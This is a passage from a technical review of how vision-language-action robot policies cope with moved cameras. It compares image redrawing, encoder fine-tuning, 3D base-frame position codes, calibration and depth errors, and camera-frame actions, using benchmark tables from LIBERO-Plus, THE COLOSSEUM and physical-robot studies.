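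| π0.5, fine-tuned on many views | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| GeoAware-VLA | 87.1 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

Redrawing the images helped both policies, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in only 49.6 percent of attempts on the Object tasks after a large camera shift. On the Long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88.6 percent of attempts with redrawn images and 92.4 percent with the original camera. Lyu and colleagues ran the released redrawing model on the Long tasks themselves and got 84.9 percent for π0.5 and 76.9 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, slightly below the published 88.6 and 78.9.

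Redrawing the image can raise or lower the success rate, depending on how well it is done. Without any correction, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0 percent of attempts on the Long tasks. Warping the image as if the whole scene were a flat table lowered this to 31.7 percent, because this misplaces everything that stands above the table. LVSM without the extra training lowered it to 33.2 percent. Projecting the pixels with exact depth from the simulator raised it to 81.1 percent.

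Redrawing also helped when Heo and colleagues moved the wrist camera instead, raising π0.5's success on the Long tasks from 28.6 to 88.6 percent.

### Tests on physical robots

Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on four tasks with a Franka arm, such as putting a lemon in a bowl, using 20 demonstrations of each. The training images came from both lenses of a stereo camera. For the test, they replaced the right-hand image with one from a second camera placed elsewhere. The uncorrected policy brought the gripper close to the target but failed to grasp or place the object precisely. With redrawing, the policy succeeded about as often as it did with the training camera.

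This was an easier test than the simulated ones. The left-hand lens had not moved, and the camera's two lenses are only about 12 cm apart, so LVSM still received an image taken from almost the same position as the one it had to recreate. Each policy also had only ten attempts per task. In a further demonstration, people moved three different handheld cameras, one of them a phone, while the robot worked. Printed markers on the table were used to determine the camera poses. The team published video of these runs but no success rates.

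Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder physical test in *VistaBot*. They trained on images from a front camera alone and tested from cameras 45° to either side, with 100 attempts per camera. π0 succeeded in 87 percent of attempts from the front, and in 22 and 28 percent from the sides. VistaBot raised its success rates from the side cameras to 65 and 72 percent. VistaBot estimates the scene's geometry, projects it into the training view and fills the holes with a video-generating model. The policy then works from that model's internal features and has to be trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that redrawing helps on a real robot, but not that an unchanged policy could have used the redrawn images.

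### Small corrections to the image encoder

Li and colleagues kept the new camera's images and changed how the model encodes them. They call the image encoder's job "spatial modeling" and the job of the language model and action network that follow it "physical modeling". They froze the language model and action network and tried two corrections to the spatial modeling.

The smaller one rescales and shifts the encoder's output:

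F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

F holds the image tokens, and γ and β each contain 2,048 learned numbers, one per token channel. The same 4,096 numbers apply to every token of every image.

The larger one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large network cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W turns d_in inputs into d_out outputs, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small, here 16, and training adjusts only A and B. A feed-forward matrix in this encoder turns 1,152 inputs into 4,304 outputs and has about 5 million weights, while its correction has 16 × (1,152 + 4,304) = 87,296 weights. With two such matrices in each of 27 layers, the corrections total 4.7 million weights, matching the published count.

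The training data consisted of one demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint along with a wrist image. The table shows success from the new viewpoints, averaged over the four LIBERO groups.

| Version of π0.5 | Trained parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 48.5% |
| Rescaled and shifted tokens | 4,096 | 87.1% |
| Low-rank correction of the image encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
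| LoRA fine-tuning of the wider model | 467 million | 90.3% |

The 90.8 percent is the average of 96.5 percent on Spatial, 97.5 on Object, 91.7 on Goal and 77.5 on Long. Its half-point lead over the wider fine-tuning could easily be due to chance. The encoder correction also raised π0 from 49.5 to 84.0 percent and OpenVLA-OFT from 50.3 to 88.0 percent, so the effect is not limited to one model.

Li and colleagues describe all the comparison model's weights as frozen except the low-rank factors, but factors of the ranks they used would have only a few tens of millions of parameters, not the 467 million reported. That total probably includes the entire image encoder, which has about 400 million weights. If so, both methods retrained the encoder, and their similar scores are weak evidence about the layers after it.

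Prompt learning is a more useful comparison. Li and colleagues froze the encoder and trained extra input tokens together with the action head. This version averaged 75.1 percent over four kinds of visual change, including camera changes, while the unadapted π0.5 averaged 83.6 percent, so correcting after the encoder did worse than no correction. But extra tokens are a weak way to adapt a model, and the obvious control would apply the same low-rank correction to only the language model or the action network.

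### The formal argument from feature drift

The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* gives a mathematical reason why such small corrections could work. Let f(v) be the features of an image v, and g(z) the probability distribution over actions when the features are z. Total variation distance, d_TV, measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

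The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the action distribution changes smoothly with the features, so that for some constant L,

d_TV(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ L‖z − z′‖

The best actions are the same for both cameras, and performance falls only because the image features drift. A rescaling and shift, or a low-rank correction, can approximately map the new camera's features back to the old camera's.

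Let z* be the average feature vector over the training images. For images from the new camera, the first assumption then gives

average of d_TV(g(f(v)), g(z*)) ≤ L × average of ‖f(v) − z*‖

If a correction reduces the root-mean-square distance between the new features and z* to at most ε, the actions differ from g(z*) by at most Lε on average.

The second assumption already implies that the failure is visual, so the theorems cannot be evidence for that claim, but they explain why a small correction could be enough if it is true.

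The choice of z* is also a problem because an average over all training images does not contain the position of the bowl in any one of them. A policy that received z* at every step would make the same prediction wherever the bowl stood, so a correction that brought every image close to z* would satisfy the theorem but ruin the policy. The bound would need to compare the features of the same scene from the two cameras.

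Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-VLA*, trained a correction this way for shifted wrist cameras. They froze the image encoder and the rest of the policy and put a small network between them, which learned to turn the features from a shifted wrist camera into the features of the same moment from the original mounting. The training target contained no actions, so the network could not learn new movements. π0.5's average success under wrist-camera shifts rose from 39.2 to 78.3 percent. This result supports the claim that changed features cause much of the failure better than the theorems do, at least for wrist cameras. The training required a large set of matched views, which the team made by rendering each of 2,000 demonstrations from ten shifted mountings.

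### Where the repair acts and where the fault lies

Both experiments suggest that after a camera shift, the policy retains the movements it learned and fails only at interpreting the image. Li and colleagues explicitly draw this conclusion.

Redrawing the image from the old camera position cannot show which layers cause the failure. A perfect redrawing would give the model the same input as in training, so every layer would work as before, whichever ones depended on the old position. AnyCamVLA's success shows that an imperfect copy of the old view is often good enough.

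The encoder experiment does involve the model's internals, but a correction in an early layer can compensate for a later layer's dependence on the camera. For example, the action network might convert a position in the image into a reach by a rule that only holds for the old camera. A corrected encoder could shift its features so that this rule gives the right reach again, leaving the rule itself unchanged in the action network.

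Li and colleagues also used data from the new viewpoint, labeled with the correct actions. Their 90.8 percent result measures how easily a model can learn one more camera position, but doesn't predict success from a position with no demonstrations. If the camera moves again, someone has to record new ones.

A robot's visible mistakes also don't establish whether the fault lies in the action part of the model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes experiments that replaced activity inside π0.5's action network with activity recorded during another task. Its diagnostic rules link confident movement to the wrong place with a disturbance in the action network. A policy that reaches confidently past the object after a camera shift may look much the same, but the experiments did not include camera shifts.

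Lyu and colleagues' measurements support the idea that policies retain their learned movements when the camera shifts. After a shift, the first movement the policies planned was off by only 1° to 4° in direction, but by 17 to 28 percent in length. Redrawing the image with exact geometry cut the length error to 3–10 percent.

The same study found that π0's apparent failure under camera shifts came mostly from the wording of the instruction. The program released with LIBERO-Plus takes each instruction from a file name, so the instruction also includes the camera settings as a string of numbers. π0 succeeded in 14.8 percent of the camera cases with this text and 68.0 percent with the plain instruction. The first figure is close to the 13.8 percent that Fei and colleagues reported for π0 on the final benchmark, so the wording largely explains that result too. Including the camera settings in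 the instruction lowered success much less for π0.5 (from 76.5 to 69.4 percent) and OpenVLA-OFT (from 62.5 to 58.2 percent).

### What the new camera cannot see

A camera moved around the table no longer captures some of the surfaces it did before. In *HOMEWARD*, the live image covered 88 percent of the old view when the estimated rotation was under 10°, and 59 percent when it was over 30°. Lyu and colleagues filled in the missing parts from a stored picture taken by the training camera. AnyCamVLA generates them with LVSM, but Heo and colleagues warn that this can fail when large areas are hidden, or when the only source camera is far from the old position.

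Lyu and colleagues also redrew the images with the simulator's exact depth and camera poses, to separate the effect of missing surfaces from that of errors in the estimated geometry. The table gives success rates in percent on the LIBERO-Plus camera cases for two task groups. The training-camera rates come from separate runs of 100 attempts per group.

| Images | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | OpenVLA-OFT, Long | π0.5, Goal | π0.5, Long |
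|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training camera | 98.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| Moved camera | 79.7 | 35.3 | 84.3 | 52.7 |
| Redrawn with exact geometry | 90.4 | 76.1 | 88.7 | 77.8 |
| The same, with the arm drawn from its joint readings | 91.4 | 83.3 | 97.1 | 91.9 |

With exact geometry alone, both policies still scored 7 to 15 points lower than with the training camera. Much of the remaining loss came from the arm, which blocks different parts of the scene from each camera position and is easily torn in the redrawn image. When the program drew the arm separately, π0.5 did as well as with the training camera, so its frozen layers evidently still worked on these tasks.

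The deployable version of *HOMEWARD* estimates the camera pose and depth from the images and draws the arm in the same way. Across all LIBERO-Plus camera cases, it raised π0.5's success rate from 76.5 to 95.1 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for AnyCamVLA with the true camera pose. AnyCamVLA still did better on the largest viewpoint shifts.

### When a still picture is enough

One of Lyu and colleagues' control experiments casts doubt on what any of these LIBERO scores mean. They gave the policies a stored picture of the workspace from the training camera, with the arm drawn in at its current pose. The objects in the picture stayed where they had been at the start of a different attempt. When this picture replaced the live image from the moved camera, success in the camera cases rose from 68.0 to 87.0 percent for π0 and from 76.5 to 82.7 percent for π0.5, but fell from 62.5 to 52.8 percent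 for OpenVLA-OFT.

π0 and π0.5 therefore hardly needed the third-person camera to locate the objects. The wrist image and the memorised layout of the tasks must have supplied most of what they used. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) found the same reliance on layout in LIBERO's Object group, where the target always stands in one of two places. In its tests, π0, π0-fast, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA never succeeded when the target stood anywhere else. On such tasks, a repair may only need to make the picture look familiar enough to set off a memorised reach, which the wrist camera then helps to correct.

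This leaves precise work largely untested. Inserting a plug into a socket takes more accuracy than placing a bowl on a plate, which can count as a success even if the bowl lands a centimetre off centre. Some policies are also sensitive to slight errors in a redrawn image. In the mildest camera cases of the Object group, *HOMEWARD* lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 88.9 to 66.7 percent.

Results on real robots are mixed. With VistaBot, π0 unplugged a charger in all 25 attempts from the training view and in 22 of 25 from each side camera. It put a box on a shelf in 23 of 25 attempts from the training view but in only 10 of 25 from one of the side cameras. Li and colleagues tested their encoder correction on a real arm in five tasks, including stacking blocks and pressing a small button, and report consistent success but not the number of attempts. Lyu and colleagues worked only in simulation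 and leave tasks that depend on close contact between gripper and object to future work.

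## Policies that are given the geometry of the scene

AnyCamVLA and *HOMEWARD* use the camera geometry to correct the images. Other policies take this geometry as input, and some of them are exceptions to the 2023 ranking, in which a new camera pose was the hardest change.

The exception comes from *THE COLOSSEUM*, a 2024 benchmark with 20 simulated tasks and 14 kinds of change. It trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task without any of these changes, then tested it 25 times per task under each one. The camera test moved the front camera and two shoulder cameras by up to 10 cm along each axis and turned them by up to 0.05 radians, or about 3°. The wrist camera's mounting did not change. VLATest used half this displacement but somewhat larger rotations.

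Two of the policies, PerAct and RVT, receive depth as well as colour images and use the known camera positions to rebuild the scene in 3D. The table shows their success rates, averaged over all 20 tasks from the published per-task results.

| Change | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Cameras moved | 36.3% | 42.2% |
| New table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| New table colour | 30.4% | 30.0% |
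| New light colour | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| New object colour | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% |

Each figure comes from 500 attempts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so moving the cameras made no measurable difference to either average. Changing colours and adding distractors lowered success much more. Moving the cameras did have large effects on some individual tasks. RVT moved a hanger from one holder to another in 80 percent of attempts with the original cameras and in none after the move, while its success at straightening a rope rose from 32 to 68 percent. These results come from a single training run of each policy, so it is unclear whether a retrained RVT would fail on the same task.

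*THE COLOSSEUM* also tested two policies that use only colour images. Moving the cameras cut one policy's average success from 2.9 to 0.8 percent and the other's from 3.4 to 2.6 percent. The paper lists camera pose among the changes that affect these policies most, which is true in relative terms, but both could barely do the tasks even before the cameras moved. They also had only about 3 million trainable weights, a tenth as many as PerAct or RVT. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that PerAct and RVT tolerate moved cameras, but weak evidence about how much success image-only policies lose.

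### Rebuilding the scene in the robot's coordinates

A pixel fixes only a ray through the room, as the pinhole equations showed. A depth camera also measures the distance z at each pixel, which picks out one point on the ray. Solving the earlier equations for that point gives

X = Rᵀ(z·K⁻¹(u, v, 1) − t)

with R, t and K as before. Applied to every pixel, this produces a cloud of coloured points in the robot base frame, and the clouds from several cameras can simply be merged. If somebody moves a camera and enters the new R and t, the corner of a block still lands at the same X. Only the choice of visible surfaces and the density of points on them change.

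*Perceiver-Actor* (2022) introduced PerAct, which sorts the points into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells covering one cubic metre, so each cell is 1 cm wide. A transformer processes the grid and scores every cell. The highest-scoring cell becomes the gripper's next target, and a motion planner moves the arm there before the cameras take new images. The network's input and output use the same coordinates, and neither includes the camera's position. During training, the program shifts and rotates the grid together with the recorded action, so the network cannot tie a movement to one part of the workspace.

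A grid of a million cells takes a lot of computation to process. *RVT* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead renders the point cloud from five virtual cameras around the workspace. These cameras stay fixed relative to the robot's base, even when a real camera moves. Each rendered image has seven values per pixel: three for colour, one for depth and three for the point's coordinates. The network produces a heat map over each image, and the program combines the maps to score points in the workspace.

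This resembles AnyCamVLA's repair, but RVT trains on the redrawn images from the start, so its training data already contain their gaps and missing surfaces. The choice of virtual positions strongly affects RVT's success rate. In an ablation without random rotations of the training scenes, RVT succeeded in 60.4 percent of attempts with the five virtual views, and in 22.9 percent when the program drew the point cloud from the positions of the four real cameras. The cameras did not move in that test, so it measures how useful the views are, not how well the policy performs from a new one.

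Both methods keep the colours of the points, which fits their sensitivity to new colours and unfamiliar objects. Their tolerance of camera shifts depends on correct values for R and t. The simulated cameras in *Perceiver-Actor* are noiseless. Simulators can also supply exact camera poses, so the camera test in *THE COLOSSEUM* represents a camera that has been moved and recalibrated. If a real camera gets knocked and turns 5°, every point 1 m away is misplaced by 8.7 cm until somebody recalibrates the camera.

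In the physical test, the team moved the front camera to two new positions and recalibrated it at each. They trained one PerAct model on five real demonstrations of each of four tasks and another in simulation, then compared the two models' success rates using R², the share of variation in one set of results that a linear fit to the other accounts for. For the camera changes, R² was between 0.46 and 0.52, so simulation accounted for about half of the variation. For changes in table colour, lighting and several other factors, it was between 0.74 and 0.94. Even a high R² could mostly reflect that easy tasks are easy in both settings, because the comparison uses success rates after each change, not the drop in success the change caused. The team ran only PerAct on the real robot, so the test doesn't show how image-only policies would perform.

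### Changing one design choice at a time

PerAct and RVT differ from the image-only policies in many ways, so *THE COLOSSEUM* cannot show which difference makes them robust. Nakura and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in September 2026. They built a policy called VGP and replaced one component at a time, keeping the training data and the rest of the design fixed.

Their main task is opening a simulated cabinet by a small knob. Two cameras look over the robot's shoulders from 0.8 to 1.2 m away, each within a 50° arc, and every demonstration uses newly drawn poses for them. A third camera sits on the wrist. The team chose views from behind the robot because the arm's base is harder to locate from there. The score, called normalized opening, is the angle to which the policy opens the door as a percentage of the angle the expert program reached. The other two tasks, Pick Place Can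 and Square Assembly, come from Jiang and colleagues' experiments with randomised cameras and tables and are scored by success rate.

VGP's image encoder outputs one token for each small square patch of the image, and its action network can look up any of these dense tokens. Many other policies compress their image features into a single vector. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature over the whole image, which discards where the feature occurred. Spatial softmax, which Diffusion Policy uses, keeps the average image position at which each feature is active. That position is a pixel location, so it corresponds to a different place in the room when the camera moves.

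The other important choice is the position code, which gives a transformer the location of each token. The usual code is the patch's row and column in the image. In the earlier example, turning the camera by 5° moved the image centre by 17 pixels, more than the 14-pixel width of a patch in DINOv2, the encoder that VGP adapts. The cabinet knob would therefore get a different code even though it had not moved.

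### Position codes tied to the robot's base

VGP gives each token the coordinates (x, y, z, h), where x, y and z are its position in metres in the robot base frame and h is its time step. For an image patch, the program uses the depth image and the camera pose to convert the centre pixel to a point in the room, as in the formula above.

The coordinates enter the network through a rotary position embedding, or RoPE. A transformer decides how much one token should draw on another from the dot product of two vectors, a query q and a key k. RoPE rotates these vectors before the multiplication, by angles proportional to the tokens' positions. For a single coordinate and a pair of vector components, with tokens at p and p′, this gives

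(T(ωp) q) · (T(ωp′) k) = q · T(ω(p′ − p)) k

Here T(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ and ω is a fixed constant. The positions appear on the right-hand side only as the difference p′ − p. VGP applies this separately to all four coordinates, hence the name 4D RoPE. The attention from the gripper's token to the knob's patch therefore depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance in metres between them along each axis. If the geometry is exact, moving the camera does not change these distances.

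Actions need positions too, but the policy has not yet chosen them. It generates a chunk of relative gripper movements by refining random noise, and at each stage of the refinement the program adds up the current movements to estimate where the gripper would be:

ĝₜ = g + Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₜ

where g is the gripper's present position and each Δ is a predicted movement. The early estimates are mostly noise, but they settle on the planned path as the movements do. By the end, each action token carries the coordinates of the place where the robot will carry it out, and can draw on image patches near that place.

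### Results with randomised cameras

The table gives averages over three training runs. All columns except the first use cameras placed at random in both training and testing.

| Policy | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet | Pick Place Can | Square Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGP | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 |
| VGP with image-patch position codes | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 |
| VGP with max pooling | 60.0 | 35.1 | 61.3 | 22.7 |
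| VGP with spatial softmax | 55.2 | 33.4 | 56.0 | 22.7 |
| VGP with a ResNet-18 encoder | 67.2 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 26.0 |
| Plücker rays | 63.6 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 22.7 |
| Canonical views | 59.1 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 32.0 |
| ACT | 58.9 | 39.2 | 35.3 | 20.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 56.1 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Randomising the cameras lowered VGP's score on the cabinet by less than 5 points, while Diffusion Policy's fell from 56.1 to 33.2. Replacing VGP's base-frame codes with image-patch codes lowered its score from 64.4 to 39.5. The base-frame codes added 10 points even with fixed cameras, so the other 15 points of this 25-point gap are a better estimate of how much they help with viewpoint changes.

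Dense tokens helped little by themselves. With image-patch codes, keeping every token gave 39.5 on the cabinet, against 33.4 and 35.1 for the two kinds of compression. The large gain came from combining dense tokens with base-frame codes, which need dense tokens because a single vector for the whole image has no single position in the room.

The versions with different position codes also give the policy different information. Depth reaches VGP only through the coordinates, so the version with image-patch codes gets neither depth images nor camera poses. The version with Plücker rays gets the camera pose but no depth. Nakura and colleagues argue that a policy needs the location of the observed pixels relative to the robot, not the location of the camera. Their results fit this view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that depth is useful.

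The canonical-views version is a fairer comparison because it uses both depth and camera poses. It redraws the scene from fixed virtual cameras, much as RVT does, and feeds the resulting images to the same encoder and action network. It scored 52.8 on the cabinet, 13 points above the version without geometry and 12 below VGP. So depth and camera poses seem to account for about half of VGP's advantage on this task, and the way VGP uses them seems to account for the other half. Nakura and colleagues suspect that holes in the redrawn images disturb an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs.

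Nakura and colleagues found that Plücker rays gave no improvement over image-patch codes on any of the three tasks with randomised cameras, whereas Jiang and colleagues found an improvement in all 18 of their comparisons. Nakura and colleagues also gave their policies the gripper's pose, which can resolve some of the ambiguity that the rays address. This might explain the difference, but neither team tested it. On Pick Place Can, Diffusion Policy succeeded 23.1 percent of the time in Jiang and colleagues' study but only 1.3 percent in Nakura and colleagues', even though Nakura and colleagues scored each run by its best checkpoint. Diffusion Policy's results on that task are therefore a poor measure of how much randomised cameras reduce success.

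No method in the study succeeded in more than 32 percent of Square Assembly attempts. VGP succeeded in 29.3 percent, slightly less than canonical views. The team did not report results for this task with fixed cameras, so the low scores may be due more to the difficulty of the assembly than to the viewpoint. VGP's coordinates are also coarse. With the focal length from the earlier example, a 14-pixel patch covers about 7 cm at a distance of 1 m, and all of it is assigned the position of its centre pixel. The encoder can still represent finer detail within the patch.

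### Cameras outside the training range

Most of these tests drew camera poses from the same range as the training data. Nakura and colleagues also tested higher and more oblique views of the cabinet that never occurred in training. Even with exact geometry, VGP's score dropped 13 points, from 64.4 to 51.4. Canonical views scored 45.6 in this test and Plücker rays 29.8. The coordinates stay correct from any position, but the encoder has to process images of the cabinet from angles it was not trained on, and different parts of the scene are hidden.

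A policy that works on points alone avoids most of this change in appearance. 3D Diffusion Policy (DP3) receives a point cloud and no images. For the comparison, the simulator picked out the cabinet's points, which were then sampled down to 4,500. DP3 scored 50.9 with fixed cameras and 43.9 with randomised ones. Diffusion Policy did better than DP3 with fixed cameras but clearly worse with randomised ones. DP3 was well behind VGP in both cases, even with the cabinet perfectly separated from its surroundings.

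The earlier *Point Cloud Matters* (2024) compared colour images, colour images with depth, and point clouds, and also found point clouds significantly more robust to changes of camera view. Nakura reports in his master's thesis, *View Generalizable Manipulation Policies* (2026), that ArticuBot, a point-cloud policy for opening doors and drawers, also remained robust when the camera was in poses absent from its training.

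Nakura and colleagues then trained VGP on 2,358 simulated demonstrations of opening microwaves and ran it on a real arm without further training. They used three cameras and made ten attempts with each of the three possible pairs. VGP grasped the door more often and opened it further than the versions with canonical views or Plücker rays. The real cameras were within the range covered in simulation, so this test is stronger evidence of transfer to a physical robot than of generalisation to new viewpoints.

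### What calibration errors cost

VGP, RVT and PerAct need a depth image and a calibrated pose for every camera, both in training and in use. Pose errors may be harder to cancel in these policies than in an image-only policy, which can compare the gripper with the object in the same image. In a policy that works in base-frame coordinates, the gripper's position comes from the joint readings and the object's from the camera, so an error in the camera's pose shifts only the object's estimated position.

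Calibration errors have done modest damage to learned policies in tests. Nakura and colleagues added random errors to the camera poses at test time for a VGP policy trained without any. The policy held up at errors of about 1 cm and 1°, the level they expect from calibration in a real laboratory. *AxisGuide* (2026) describes a policy that uses the calibration to project the gripper's position into the camera image. It scored 64.8 with exact calibration and between 61.4 and 63.3 when the camera's assumed position was off by 3 cm and its angle by up to 6°. Without the projection, the same policy scored 52.4. That test moved objects but not cameras, though the calibration errors were about as large as the shifts in VLATest.

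Systems that plan directly from measured geometry are much less tolerant of errors. *WorldSketch* (2026) builds an explicit model of the scene and derives the robot's movements from it. The next table compares episodes run with simulated errors to the same episodes run without them.

| Error | Successes with the error | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pose off by 1 cm and 1° | 14 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
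| Camera pose off by 2 cm and 2° | 7 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Depth noise of 0.5 cm | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Depth noise of 1 cm | 9 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Depth noise of 2 cm | 4 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 10% of depth pixels missing | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Six patches of depth missing | 11 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

An error of 2 cm and 2° removed about two thirds of the successes. A rotation of 2° alone displaces a point 1 m away by 3.5 cm. The counts are small and come from one run per condition, so the smaller differences could be chance. The large differences show how much performance a system can lose when it uses the coordinates uncorrected. A network that also processes the images has a way to correct them.

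### What depth errors cost

Depth noise affected VGP more than calibration errors did. Its score on the cabinet declined as Nakura and colleagues added random noise to the depth images at test time. They expect training with such noise to help, and they trained with it for the microwave experiment.

Real depth cameras also leave holes, where they return no value. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured noise and holes on real cameras and reproduced each separately in simulation. At the robot's working distance, the wrist camera had noise of 0.19 mm but returned no value for 16.4 percent of its pixels. The third-person camera had noise of 2.86 mm and returned no value for 2.1 percent. The policies were versions of ACT that took colour and depth images from both cameras, and their task was to pick up a cube.

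Depth without holes raised success by about 10 points over colour images alone. Most of this gain remained at 20 times the measured noise, or about 4.5 mm on the wrist camera. With holes at the measured rate, the gain was between −1.3 and +1.8 points, depending on the image encoder. Part of the cause was a second input that marks missing pixels, with which the policies learned to ignore depth almost entirely. Filling each hole from the nearest valid pixel and marking every pixel as valid restored most of the gain.

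A policy trained on perfect depth and then run with a real sensor can do worse than one that uses no depth. In tests by Rasool and colleagues, policies trained on depth images without holes and tested on images with holes scored 27 points below the colour-only policy with one pretrained encoder and 14 points below it with another. This matters for policies like VGP, whose training in simulation starts from perfect depth. However, the tests never moved the cameras. The policies also received depth as an extra image, and a policy that converts depth to coordinates may respond differently to holes.

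Poor depth data hurts performance most on tasks with thin objects or tight fits. RVT failed all ten of its real attempts to put a marker into a mug or bowl, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to sparse and noisy point clouds. It succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts at the other tasks. *SpatialActor* (2025) compared its own policy with RVT-2, RVT's successor, after adding noise to the point clouds. At the lightest noise level, RVT-2 trailed by 13.9 points on average and by 88 points at inserting a peg. These gaps include any advantage the newer policy had without noise, so they overstate the effect of the noise alone.

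### Getting by with less

Some policies tolerate moved cameras without a depth sensor. In *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) add a second image pathway to π0.5 that receives colour images with the camera poses. They first train this pathway to predict one camera's view from the views of other cameras, which forces it to represent the scene's layout. The wrist cameras supply many different poses for this training as the arms move. On 16 simulated two-armed tasks, moving the cameras lowered π0.5's success rate from 48.9 to 32.9 percent, but VersaCamVLA's only from 53.4 to 52.6 percent. The method still needs calibrated cameras, which Han and colleagues list as a limitation.

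A policy may be able to recover the calibration from the images. *OA-WAM* (2026) presents a policy that estimates object poses. It succeeded in 89.9 percent of the LIBERO-Plus camera cases. Using the wrist view to estimate how far the external camera had moved raised this to 92.6 percent, and supplying the camera's true pose raised it to 94.4 percent. With the wrist view masked, success was 77.9 percent. Exact calibration therefore raised success by at most 4.5 points, much less than the 12 points lost by masking the wrist view.

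## Vision-language-action models tested on real robots with moved cameras

The physical tests of moved cameras described so far were small. The 2023 experiment with a turned robot head used 24 attempts, and AnyCamVLA's trial on a Franka arm used ten per task. Between August 2025 and November 2026, six studies ran VLAs on real arms with the camera in a new place, one with 300 attempts at each camera offset. Each study tested a remedy and also ran ordinary VLAs for comparison. The performance those ordinary VLAs lost shows how large the problem is on real robots.

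### Predicting movements relative to the camera

Four of the six studies train the network to output movements in the camera's coordinates, where "right" means right in the picture, rather than only in the robot base frame. The conversion follows from the formula for camera coordinates, R·X + t. If the gripper moves from p₁ to p₂ in the robot base frame, its movement in camera coordinates is

(R·p₂ + t) − (R·p₁ + t) = R·(p₂ − p₁)

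The camera's position t cancels out. To drive the arm, a program multiplies the predicted movement by Rᵀ, which converts it back to the base frame.

Suppose the picture shows the target 10 cm to the right of the gripper, and the camera has swung 15° around the table since training. A base-frame policy that responds to the picture as it did in training sends the arm 15° off course and misses by 2 × 10 × sin 7.5° ≈ 2.6 cm. A camera-frame policy outputs "10 cm to the right", and converting that to the base frame with the new R sends the arm in the correct direction. But someone has to measure the new R, because with the old one the camera-frame policy also misses by 2.6 cm.

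Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, compared the two kinds of action using Dita, a VLA with 334 million parameters. They call the camera-frame version OC-VLA, for "observation-centric". They pretrained Dita on DROID, a public dataset with 1,417 calibrated camera viewpoints, and fine-tuned it on ten demonstrations of each of 15 tasks, all filmed by one fixed camera. They also trained π0 and OpenVLA-OFT on these demonstrations. They then tested with another camera mounted near the first, making ten attempts per task. The paper doesn't state the distance or angle between the two cameras. None of the cameras was on the wrist.

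Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *OC-VLA++*, repeated the comparison on six tasks with 20 attempts each. They moved the camera in four steps, and the two furthest poses were more than 15 cm and 10° from the training pose. They used Dita and their own VLA, which is built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B. The table gives success rates in percent, each based on 150 attempts at the nearby camera or 120 at the largest shift.

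| Camera change | Policy | Training camera | New camera | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby camera | OpenVLA-OFT | 63.3 | 42.0 | 21.3 |
| Nearby camera | π0 | 50.7 | 34.7 | 16.0 |
| Nearby camera | Dita, base frame | 58.0 | 41.3 | 16.7 |
| Nearby camera | Dita, camera frame | 68.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 |
| Largest shift | Dita, base frame | 61.7 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Largest shift | Dita, camera frame | 68.3 | 40.8 | 27.5 |
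| Largest shift | Qwen-based, base frame | 52.5 | 30.8 | 21.7 |
| Largest shift | Qwen-based, camera frame | 60.0 | 37.5 | 22.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost 32 of its 95 successes after the switch to the nearby camera. OC-VLA did best from both the old camera and the new one. Its success rate dropped only 2.7 points less than the base-frame version's, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. At the largest shift, the drops were again nearly equal for camera-frame and base-frame actions. Camera-frame policies kept a slightly larger share of their original success rate in all three pairs, so there may be a small real effect, but most of their advantage was present before the camera moved.

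The gain in robustness is so small because the training camera stays fixed. If every demonstration comes from one camera, R never changes, and the camera-frame labels are the base-frame labels rotated by a fixed angle. The network learns almost the same thing from either set of labels, and in both cases it has not been trained on images from other viewpoints. The conversion corrects the direction of the movement but cannot help the network locate the object.

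In another test on eight tasks, the 2025 team varied the camera's position slightly while collecting demonstrations, then recalibrated it before the trials. The camera-frame policy had 10 more successes than the base-frame policy in 80 attempts, compared with 9 more when the camera was fixed. The margin grew by only one success, though the team interprets this as a growing benefit.

### Success after turns of 5°, 10° and 15°

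If a camera is knocked out of place, its pose relative to the robot is no longer known. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CamVLA, which adds a network of 6.3 million parameters to an existing VLA to estimate this pose from the image encoder's features. A fixed calculation then uses the estimate to convert the policy's predicted movement from the camera's frame to the robot's. Training requires measured camera poses as labels, but the trained policy runs without calibration.

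The physical test used a Franka arm without a wrist camera on five household tasks. The team recorded 100 demonstrations per task from each of five cameras, then moved three of those cameras horizontally around the robot's base. They ran 20 attempts for each combination of task, camera and offset, so each success rate below comes from 300 attempts and has a standard error under 3 percentage points. GR00T N1.7 is an open VLA from NVIDIA.

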